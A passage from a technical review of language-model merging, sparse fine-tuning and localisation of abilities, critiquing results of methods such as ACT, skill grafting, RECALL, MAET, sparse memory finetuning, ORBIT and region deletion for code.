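| + DARE | 88.6 | 13.2 |
| + ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| + fine-tuning only | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| + task arithmetic and fine-tuning | 84.0 | 17.1 |
| + TIES and fine-tuning | 82.0 | 15.7 |
| + DARE and fine-tuning | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| + ACT and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 19.2 |

Without fine-tuning, ACT changed 4.73% of the parameters and closed about 28% of the gap between the two original models on science (3.7 of 13.2 points). The other merging methods closed at most 8% of the gap. ACT's mathematics score fell by 0.8 points, which is only four of the 500 test questions.

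ACT with fine-tuning closed about half of the gap, compared with a third for fine-tuning alone. It also kept more of the mathematics on average, but lost 4.4 points in Chinese. This version of ACT uses larger masks than the copy without training, covering 11.35% of the parameters instead of 4.73%, and a scaling factor of 0.7.

The science results varied a good deal between languages:

| Language | General model | Mathematics model | ACT | Fine-tuning only | ACT and fine-tuning |
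|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bengali | 20.5 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| Hungarian | 26.1 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| Japanese | 27.5 | 11.6 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| Korean | 26.8 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Swahili | 21.4 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Telugu | 21.4 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Thai | 28.4 | 12.3 | 15.0 | 21.9 | 19.9 |
| Vietnamese | 30.6 | 11.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

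Copying alone raised the score in every language, though only by about a point in Arabic and Hungarian, where task arithmetic did better. Fine-tuning lowered the Swahili score from 15.4% before the repair to 11.6% with ACT and 8.0% without it. In Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese, fine-tuning alone scored higher than fine-tuning with ACT. On average, fine-tuning with ACT scored 2.5 points higher than fine-tuning alone, but much of that difference came from Telugu, where it scored ten points higher. Over the other eight languages, the average difference was about 1.6 points.

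Some of ACT's lead may come from how its settings were chosen. Jin and colleagues searched nine scaling factors and more than two dozen mask sizes. If they picked the best combination by its score on the same test questions, the reported result is somewhat too high. Fine-tuning alone had no such settings, and its learning rate was fixed. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability.

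They also report no test that copies random rows with the same scaling factor but without enlarging the changes as DARE does. When they copied only 1% of the parameters, DARE multiplied the changes by 100 and the model broke down. This shows that ACT is more stable than DARE at 1%, but an ordinary random copy might have been stable too. With a fixed scaling factor of 0.5, ACT restored more of the science ability than the other sparse methods when it changed up to 10% of the parameters, and again from 50% upwards, but they claim no advantage between those two levels.

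At a scaling factor of 1, task arithmetic would replace all of the mathematics model's weights with the general model's, so it should reproduce the general model's scores. Yet Jin and colleagues found that relatively large factors did not restore those scores. They suspect that the models' configurations are mismatched as well as their weights. As the comparison of activations showed, the two models use very different values for a setting that controls how attention represents distance. A merged model can have only one value, which will suit either the copied rows or the original ones. Copying weights alone may therefore not restore all of the lost performance.

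### Below the guessing score

A bigger problem for the repair is the science test itself, on which the general model scored 25.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. The questions come from *BenchMAX*, a set of tests in 17 languages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 448 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and had them translated and checked by native speakers.

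*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts score only 34% on GPQA, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 might well know almost none of the answers. On 448 questions, guessing usually gives between 21% and 29%. Seven of the general model's nine scores are in this range, with Bengali just below it and Vietnamese a little above. These scores are therefore hardly any evidence that the general model had the ability ACT was supposed to restore.

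The mathematics model's score of 12.3% is too low to be explained by ignorance of science, since guessing among the options should get about a quarter right. To score much lower, the model would have to systematically avoid the right answers or give answers that the scoring program can't read. Unreadable answers are far more likely. The BenchMAX prompt lists the options and calls for step-by-step thinking but doesn't include an instruction to finish with a letter, so a mathematics model could easily end with a number or formula instead. Harmon and colleagues found that this model often followed prompts poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

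If every readable answer were a pure guess, the mathematics model's score would imply that the program could read 49% of its answers, or about 220 of 448. That share would rise to 64% after copying and 77% after ACT with fine-tuning. An increase in readable answers could therefore explain the whole improvement, even if none of the models knew any science. Always answering (B) would be expected to score about 25%, more than any of the repaired models scored in any language.

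Other results on BenchMAX suggest that the scoring misses answers. Huang and colleagues report averages over 17 languages of 20.6% for the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.9% for Gemma 2 9B, all below the guessing level. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.4%, so further training can raise a relative of the mathematics model to the guessing level without any channels from the general model. The test can measure science ability in stronger models, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.4%.

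The general model may still have a little ability in science. If the program could read 85% of the model's answers and 30% of those were right, the model would also score 25.5%. The averages can't distinguish this case from pure guessing. It is also more plausible that copying the channels repaired language or format than science, because the science masks seem to reflect the language more than the subject.

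The repair may still be worthwhile, because a model that gives readable answers in Korean is more useful than one that doesn't. Jin and colleagues could find out what it repairs by reporting how many answers were readable, or by comparing the probabilities that each model gives to the four answer letters. School mathematics in the same nine languages would be a better test, because the answers are numbers, which a model will rarely guess correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B averages 63.4% on these problems across BenchMAX's languages. Jin and colleagues already have masks for mathematics in all nine languages.

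### Merging three specialists

Jin and colleagues also tried to combine three models built on LLaMA-2-13B: WizardMath for mathematics, Tulu-2-DPO for science and WizardLM for code. They added parts of all three task vectors to the original LLaMA-2-13B, without fine-tuning afterwards. The scores are for English:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 63.6 | 24.1 | 12.2 | 33.3 |
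| Tulu-2-DPO | 34.0 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| WizardLM | 55.2 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 68.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 | 41.6 |
| TIES | 66.4 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 41.0 |
| DARE | 68.4 | 25.4 | 31.1 | 41.6 |
| ACT | 66.8 | 24.3 | 34.2 | 41.8 |

Merging clearly works here, since all four merged models beat the best specialist's average and even beat WizardMath at mathematics. But ACT's lead over its rivals is negligible. The code scores are consistent with a test of 164 tasks, so ACT solved four more of them than task arithmetic, but it solved four fewer of the 250 mathematics problems. The science scores are all close to the guessing level, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the merged models kept Tulu-2's strengths.

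The test doesn't provide evidence for sparse transfer either, because the mask for each ability contained 90% of the channels. With masks that large, ACT is nearly the same as task arithmetic. If Jin and colleagues chose 90% because smaller masks did worse, the result counts slightly against the idea that a few channels are enough.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that adding whole task vectors should work when the vectors are roughly orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions. In a model with two weights, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), which keeps both in full, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, 0), which erases both. The survey adds that this picture is incomplete, because a network isn't linear and combined changes can have effects that neither has separately. The LLaMA-2 specialists were fine-tuned in the ordinary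 way on fairly little data, and their activations differ much less than those of the Qwen2.5 pair. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is why all the methods worked well on them.

### Grafting a skill into its original model

An earlier study of much smaller models, *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), gives better evidence that a small set of weights can carry a skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights into the original model, which they call grafting. With at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) copied, the grafted models reached about 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy. For GPT-2, copying 0.05% was enough.

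Their search selects weights by how they affect performance on the task. It begins with the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, then gives every weight an adjustable number that sets how much of the fine-tuned value to use. It adjusts these numbers for 100 steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. At such small sizes, the selected weights did much better than the most-changed weights or random ones. This is a more direct test than ACT's search, which never checks whether copying a channel helps.

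Keeping 95% of the accuracy is less impressive when guessing already scores high. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning reached 88.0% and the graft 84.7%, so the graft kept about 91% of the advantage over guessing, which is still impressive for so few weights. Random dropping, as in DARE, can't easily explain this result, because keeping one change in 10,000 would mean multiplying it by 10,000.

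A search that uses the task's loss is a form of training, so it could find a new solution instead of the one that fine-tuning produced. Panigrahi and colleagues checked whether the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answers, right or wrong. The models agreed on an average of 95% of questions in single-sentence tasks and 89% in two-sentence tasks, so the graft seems to reproduce much of the fine-tuned model's behavior. The grafted model was also less overconfident. On two-sentence tasks, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3.6 points, compared with 13.2 for full fine-tuning. Many of the changes that the graft left out may have increased the model's confidence more than its skill.

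Panigrahi and colleagues also found that when one model learned several tasks together, the weights selected for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared more of them. Grafting the weights for some of the tasks gave the model those skills and related ones, but not the others.

The result depends on how the model was trained. These experiments used stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, which is much more common for large language models, no sparse graft performed well until a penalty on the total movement of the weights was added during fine-tuning. Whether a new skill sits in a few weights may therefore depend more on the training method than on the skill. A developer who wants to move a skill later could train the model in a way that keeps the skill in a few weights, but ACT is meant to repair existing models, which were not trained with that in mind.

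### Copying at some tokens, or copying activations

A grafted row affects every token the model reads or writes, but a skill may need the new weights at only a few of them. Researchers tested this on four models of 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on facts about which actors appeared together in films. They used the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none.

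At the last token, most of the effect came from the attention output projection and the feed-forward blocks. These are whole matrices that hold a large share of the model's weights, so the knowledge was localised to a token position but not to a few channels. Permanently copying a few rows, as ACT does, can't make use of localisation by position.

Copying activations can also repair a model, and a small exploratory experiment did so with only 17 attention heads. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fine-tuning that made it give harmful medical advice. The clean model ran on the same prompts, and the outputs of its 17 heads replaced those of the harmful model's heads. The search for these heads tested how much each replacement favoured safe answers and rejected those that disturbed a general science test. Another language model then rated the answers to 36 new questions, without knowing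 which model had written them:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The repaired model performed almost as well as the clean one. On a multiple-choice measure, repairing the 17 heads also had about five times the effect of repairing 17 random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, repairing the parts found by a similar search raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. As with ACT, the parts that mattered weren't those that training had changed most.

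This doesn't show that the heads' weights contain the safe behavior. A head's output depends on what the model computed in earlier layers, so replacing it also brings in the effects of the clean model's other weights. Copying only the weights of the same 17 heads could have a much smaller effect. The method also requires running both models at once. A developer who has the clean model could use it instead, unless the fine-tuned model has learned something else worth keeping.

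Installing the harmful behavior was harder than removing it. When the experimenter added the direction that separates the two models to the clean model, safe answers fell from 14 of 15 to 9, but a random direction of the same size also lowered them to 12. Only two answers became unsafe, compared with one for the random direction. These numbers are very small, and the experiment didn't try copying the heads the other way. The asymmetry still fits the finding that specialised models often keep knowledge they no longer express. The fine-tuning had left the original weights in place and trained a small addition to them, so a modest change may have been enough to restore the original behavior.

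### What a large difference should mean

Activations can also guide a merge without selecting any channels. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, mix two or more models layer by layer, with more weight for models whose activations resemble those of the newest one. They choose 20 typical examples from the new task's data, run them through every model and average each layer's activations over the tokens. The similarity of models p and q at a layer is the average over the examples of

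exp(−‖r(p) − r(q)‖² / 2σ²)

Here r(p) and r(q) are the two models' averaged activations, the bars stand for the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for very different ones. RECALL calculates each model's share of the merged layer by raising e to the power of that model's similarity to the newest model, then dividing by the sum of these values for all models.

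When RECALL merges a fine-tuned model with its predecessor, each model's share of a layer depends on its similarity to the fine-tuned model, which is always 1 for the fine-tuned model itself. If the predecessor's similarity in that layer is also 1, each model gets half the weight. If it is 0, the fine-tuned model gets e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the predecessor gets 27%. The shares always fall within these limits, so RECALL stays fairly close to an ordinary average.

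Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B-chat on five tasks, including sentiment, medical questions and translation. When one fine-tuned model was merged with the original, the method had the highest average score, 45.0. On tasks not used in fine-tuning, it scored 38.9, 7.9% better than the best rival method. Merging all five fine-tuned models gave an average of 62.8, and adding the original model lowered this to 56.9.

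These results look more favourable to merging than those of Harmon and colleagues, who found that mixing in even a small share of the old weights often made models worse. The difference may come from how much training had changed the models' weights. Wang and colleagues trained their specialists with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to small additions to the weight matrices, whereas some of Harmon and colleagues' models had gone through much heavier training. RECALL may therefore do little for a heavily trained model like Qwen2.5-Math.

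RECALL and ACT also treat activation differences in opposite ways. ACT takes a large difference as a sign that the specialised model is missing something, and moves that channel towards the general model. RECALL gives the older model less influence where the activations differ more. Both choices make some sense, because a large difference can mark an ability that training damaged or a new one that training created. A developer can't tell which from the size of the difference, and has to change the channel and measure both abilities to find out.

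## Does training only selected parameters prevent forgetting?

Repairing a specialised model requires a second model that still has the lost ability. Developers who control the training can instead try to prevent the loss by finding the parts that a new ability needs, training those and freezing the rest. This protects old abilities only if they make little use of the weights that change. In the earlier two-weight example, training changed only one weight, and the model still got its old example wrong.

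### Extracting mathematics from English

*Extracting and Transferring Abilities for Building Multi-lingual Ability-Enhanced Large Language Models* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents MAET, a method aimed at improving a language model's mathematical ability in languages that have little mathematical training text. MAET needs mathematical text only in English, plus ordinary text in every language.

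MAET starts with a short trial training on English mathematical text. It ranks the model's neurons by how far they moved and keeps the top 5%. (The paper uses "neuron" loosely for trainable parts anywhere in the network.) A similar trial on ordinary English text finds the neurons for English. The main training then produces two models. One learns from mathematical and ordinary text and changes only neurons on either list. The other learns from ordinary English text and changes only the English neurons. The ability component R is

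R = α · (θ_both − θ₀) − β · (θ_English − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ_both is the weights after training on both kinds of text, and θ_English is the weights after training on ordinary English alone. The researchers set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2. If two weights start at (2, 5) and end at (3, 7) in θ_both and (2, 6) in θ_English, the changes are (1, 2) and (0, 1), so R is (0.8, 1.6) − (0, 0.2) = (0.8, 1.4).

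The subtraction removes surprisingly little of the English component. If the effects of the two kinds of text add up, mathematics contributed (1, 1) in this example and English (0, 1), so R contains 80% of the mathematics change and 60% of the English one. Even so, performance fell sharply when the researchers skipped the subtraction and used the raw difference between the mathematics model and the original. They seem to have dropped the factor of 0.8 as well, so the missing subtraction may not be the only reason for the fall.

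To transfer the ability, MAET builds a similar component for each language and combines them. It then compares the ability component with the combined language component in each weight matrix and selects the matrices where the two are least similar, which are 80% of the matrices for mathematics and 60% for science. All matrices receive the language component, and the selected ones also receive 0.2 times the ability component, which is (0.16, 0.28) in the example. So MAET's training is sparse, but its transfer step adds the ability component to most of the network's matrices.

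The table shows accuracy on school mathematics for LLaMA-3 8B. Full training and LoRA both used the English mathematical text and the ordinary text in all the languages.

| Training | Spanish | Chinese | Bengali | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 38.8 | 28.8 | 20.4 | 34.1 |
| All weights | 46.8 | 42.0 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 36.2 |
| LoRA | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| MAET | 49.6 | 41.6 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 37.2 |

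MAET solved 31 more of the 1,000 problems (250 per language) than the original model, but only ten more than full training, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of matrices also seems to matter little, since the average was still 36.4 when the researchers limited the transfer to the query projections, about 12% of the selected matrices.

A separate test measured forgetting after training on English mathematical text:

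| Training | MMLU | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | OpenbookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 36.0 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| All weights | 58.5 | 28.7 | 39.6 | 61.4 |
| MAET | 61.1 | 36.0 | 47.4 | 65.0 |

Full training lowered the HumanEval score by 7.3 points and the MBPP score by 7.0, while MAET lowered neither. But Chen, Song and colleagues don't report how much mathematics the two models learned in this test. If MAET used the same scaling factors as before, it added only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the change from training on both kinds of text, before the subtraction. A model changed so little might keep its other abilities whichever weights were trained. The test also doesn't include LoRA or a model with a random 5% of neurons trained. The random control is especially important because training random neurons worked nearly as well as training language neurons in the earlier translation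 experiments.

### Memory slots that other texts rarely use

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, provide better evidence that the choice of parameters matters. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer replaces one feed-forward block. This layer is a table of about a million slots, each holding a trainable list of numbers, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. When the model learns a new fact, the researchers train only the slots that this fact uses often and other text uses rarely. They score each slot with a formula from document search:

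score = (c / C) · log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

c is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, C is its total number of reads, B is the number of background batches of ordinary web text (1,000), and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. If a batch makes 10,000 reads, a slot with 200 reads that appears in every background batch scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0. A slot with 50 reads that appears in nine background batches scores 0.005 × log(100.1), or about 0.023. The second slot is therefore the better one to train, even though the batch reads the first four times as often.

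A model with a memory layer learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with 500 memory slots trained at each step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. Learning the same facts lowered the score by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. Those two results came from a model without a memory layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which slots to train.

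In the memory model, the choice of which slots to train affects forgetting even when the number of slots is the same. When Lin and colleagues trained the same number of slots but chose them only by how often the batch read them, the model learned about as much and forgot more. With just 50 slots, the choice made a bigger difference to both learning and forgetting. Forgetting also increased when they used the trivia questions instead of web text as the background for choosing slots. The comparison doesn't control for how much the model's answers changed, though, so well-chosen slots may help because they disturb the model less.

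Forgetting also depends on the optimizer. Lin and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained the memory slots with stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW. But the optimizer can't explain the whole advantage, because sparse memory training also caused less forgetting than the other methods when they all used AdamW.

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it on medical exam questions. One version in the table could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the rest of the model. Lower perplexity is better.

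| Training | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory slots | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory slots, adjustable strength | 37.8 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| All weights | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The methods that forgot less also learned less. The adjustable version gained 3.4 points on medicine and lost 3.3 on trivia, while LoRA gained 4.6 and lost 6.3. Memory training still has the better ratio of gains to losses, but its advantage is smaller than the first version's results suggest. Gupta and colleagues also point out that they first trained the new memory layers on general conversations, and didn't separate the effect of that stage from that of sparse updates.

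*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) likewise reports minimal forgetting with memory layers, while full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on school mathematics. But the fully fine-tuned models also learned little of the new material, so the settings used for full fine-tuning may have been poor.

### The subnetwork that reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning might change only a small set of parameters even when no one selects them in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that this could be why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does.

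They then repeated the training of two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched the fully trained ones almost weight for weight, and their average scores were slightly higher (41.9% against 40.3%, and 72.2% against 69.8%). Updating these weights alone is therefore enough to produce the training gains. But a developer has to finish an ordinary training run to learn which weights they are.

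Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost. For example, the next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, while adding 0.005 raises it to 1.0078. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Reinforcement learning had made small changes throughout the network, many of which bfloat16 had rounded away.

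The changes that remain visible overlap across training runs more than chance would predict. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query projection, of the weights that changed in either of two runs, an average of 58% changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. In another model, the researchers scrambled the arrangement of two layers without altering what they computed. The overlap in those layers then fell to the chance level, so it seems to depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged.

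Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of which weights to train affects how well a model learns. They trained either the half of the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions or the other half, and training the first half gave the worst results. The best selection covered about 70% of the weights, favouring small ones and those outside the strongest directions. Training it followed the course of full training more closely than training a random selection of the same size. The experiment didn't measure what the model forgot.

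Sparse changes and good retention may also have a common cause. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Training on a model's own answers also tends to reduce forgetting. Sparsity could therefore reflect how little the model had to change, rather than explain why it kept its abilities.

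### Limiting how far the model moves

If small changes protect old abilities, a developer could limit the total change without choosing which weights to train. *ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring the distance between the current and original models after every training step. When the distance exceeds a limit, it replaces each weight with the average of its current and original values, then continues training.

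The main measure of distance is the share of weights whose sign has flipped, with a limit of 0.7% or 0.75%. For example, a weight that moves from −1 to 0.4 has flipped, and averaging it with its original value gives −0.3, which restores the sign. A weight that moves from −1 to 2 needs two averaging steps, which bring it to 0.5 and then −0.25. ORBIT can repeat the averaging until the model is back within the limit, though one step was always enough in the experiments.

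Verma and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B to recommend products by writing new tokens that identify the next item a customer will choose. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed essentially all of its text abilities within 2,000 steps. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original didn't produce a model that was good at both recommendations and text. The table shows results for sports and outdoor products. The text score is an average over eight benchmarks, and recall is the percentage of cases where the right product was among the model's top ten suggestions.

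| Training | Text score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 0 |
| All weights | 15.5 | 3.76 |
| All weights, with a penalty for distance | 15.8 | 3.53 |
| Averaging every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.15 |
| ORBIT | 29.0 | 2.58 |

ORBIT kept about two thirds of the text ability that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed, and achieved about two thirds of fine-tuning's recall. It did this without selecting parameters, so selection isn't essential for reducing forgetting. The distance limit may not be essential either, because averaging at fixed intervals gave similar results in a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 48.1 on text and 2.54 on recall, compared with 47.9 and 2.58 for ORBIT.

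Some of the benefit may come from a lower learning rate. Both averaging methods used 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 0.02. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the lower rate could have preserved some text ability by itself, but Verma and colleagues report no run that used the lower rate without averaging.

The size of the change can't fully explain forgetting, whether it is measured in a model's weights or in its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance between weights predicted forgetting much less well than the change in answers did. But in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the change in answers, measured by KL divergence, and the loss of other abilities. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

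Researchers could test whether the location of the trained weights matters apart from how much training changes the model. They could train only the located weights in one model, only random weights in another and all weights in a third, until all three had learned the new task equally well and their answers had changed by the same amount. If the model trained on located weights still forgot less, location would matter in its own right. None of these studies makes that comparison.

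### The best place to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of localisation more directly by changing single facts. It studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each one with causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name of the building lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5, because those layers have restored half of the lost probability.

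They then used ROME, an editing method that rewrites the down projection of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. If the fact is stored where tracing locates it, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

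ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an edit that is more like tracing, in which the model has to recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing helped predict success in this case, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

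An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model normally gets it. A successful intervention at one location is therefore weak evidence that the ability sits there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), the experimenters picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the change to each that would make the model most truthful. Five of these heads worked as well as an edit of 16 heads, although none of the five carried a strong signal of whether a statement was true. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for deleting knowledge, describes experiments in which changing random regions worked as well as changing located ones.

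These results might mean that location doesn't matter, or only that current methods find the wrong location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by choosing in advance where models would store new knowledge. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. In most of the network, training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the weights. Existing deletion methods mostly missed the right weights, but when given the correct location, even a simple method removed the details effectively.

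Knowing where a model stores a piece of knowledge can therefore guide an intervention if different pieces are stored separately. Ordinary training may not separate them this well. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that, with the same data and deletion methods, models with more separate representations could lose the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest.

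For *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues also trained a second set of models in which the personal details could change any weight, rather than only 5% of them. General benchmark scores stayed close to their original values with both kinds of training, apart from a difference of about four points on one science test. Both kinds of training also included billions of tokens of ordinary pretraining text, which could change every weight. Replaying this text probably protected the models' earlier abilities, and the 5% restriction added little further protection.

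## Does a removed ability stay removed?

Most deletion experiments measure a model's score right after the deletion, but even a score of zero doesn't show that the ability is gone. Suppose a model works out sums in layer 20 and a head in layer 25 carries the answers to the output. Deleting that head makes the model fail every sum, even though layer 20 still computes the answers. A little retraining could open another route to the output without the model having to relearn arithmetic. The low-rank edit that pushed a model's accuracy on calculations to 0%, far below guessing, may have only blocked the answers from reaching the output.

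This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

### A coding region that survives compression

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, tested whether weights that matter for coding in one version of a model still matter after a developer compresses or adapts it. They scored each weight by

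I = Σ_d |θ · Σₓ g(x)|

Here θ is the weight, g(x) is the gradient of the loss on text x, the inner sum runs over the texts in one programming language, and the outer sum runs over the languages d. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. If the weight is 0.5 and its gradients on two Java texts are 2 and 1, Java contributes 1.5. If the gradients were 2 and −2, they would cancel, so Java would contribute nothing.

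The code came from ten programming languages, not including Python. Kum and colleagues took the top k% of weights for code and, much as MathNeuro does, dropped those that were also in the top k% for Wikipedia articles. With k = 0.5, this left about 24 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they removed the same number of other weights from each matrix, with the same distribution of sizes. This rules out the possibility that the damage comes merely from deleting large weights.

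The table shows the results for k = 0.5% in three instruction-tuned models. HumanEval consists of 164 Python tasks.

| Model | Weights removed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| | Coding region | 0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.3 |
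| | Coding region | 0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| | Coding region | 0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.5 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |

The region seems to support programming in general, since the search used no Python and the models still lost all their Python ability. But it isn't specific to code. Llama-3.1-8B lost 63.5 points on school mathematics, compared with 7 in the control, which fits the damage Armstrong and colleagues saw when they removed code neurons. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". The result is cleanest in the smallest model, which still solved more than half of the mathematics problems. Those problems require written solutions, so the model's zero on HumanEval can't come from a general failure to write long answers.

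They then changed the models in seven ways. Three methods stored each weight in 4 bits, three set 30% of the weights to zero, and the seventh replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, using the same 500 general instructions. This gave 21 pairs of original and changed models. Removing the original region from the changed model lowered its HumanEval score to zero or near zero in almost every pair. Mistral-7B with LoRA kept the most, just under a tenth of its score. After the control deletions, models kept at least 61% of their scores.

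When Kum and colleagues searched the changed models again, however, they found rather different regions. Each new region contained between 22% and 73% of the old one, with a median of about 60%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different sample texts recovered at least 92.7% of the original region on average, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

To see which weights mattered, they removed three groups separately: the weights in both regions, those only in the old region, and those only in the new one. Removing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, including most of the pairs where they were the smallest group. In one compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B, removing 4.2 million shared weights lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8% to 0.6%, while removing 6.1 million weights only in the old region lowered it to 18.9%. The comparison did not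 control for the size of the weights, and weights that rank highly twice are probably the most influential ones. Removing the shared weights alone brought the score to zero in only four pairs, so the other weights contribute too.

A developer can therefore locate the coding region once and still use it after compressing the model. But the experiment doesn't test whether a deletion lasts, because Kum and colleagues always deleted the region after changing the model and did no retraining afterwards. Compression and training on 500 general instructions are also unlikely to move the coding ability elsewhere in the model. A test of permanence would delete the region first, then train the model on code and compare its progress with that of a model that had never learned to program.

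### Parts that compensate

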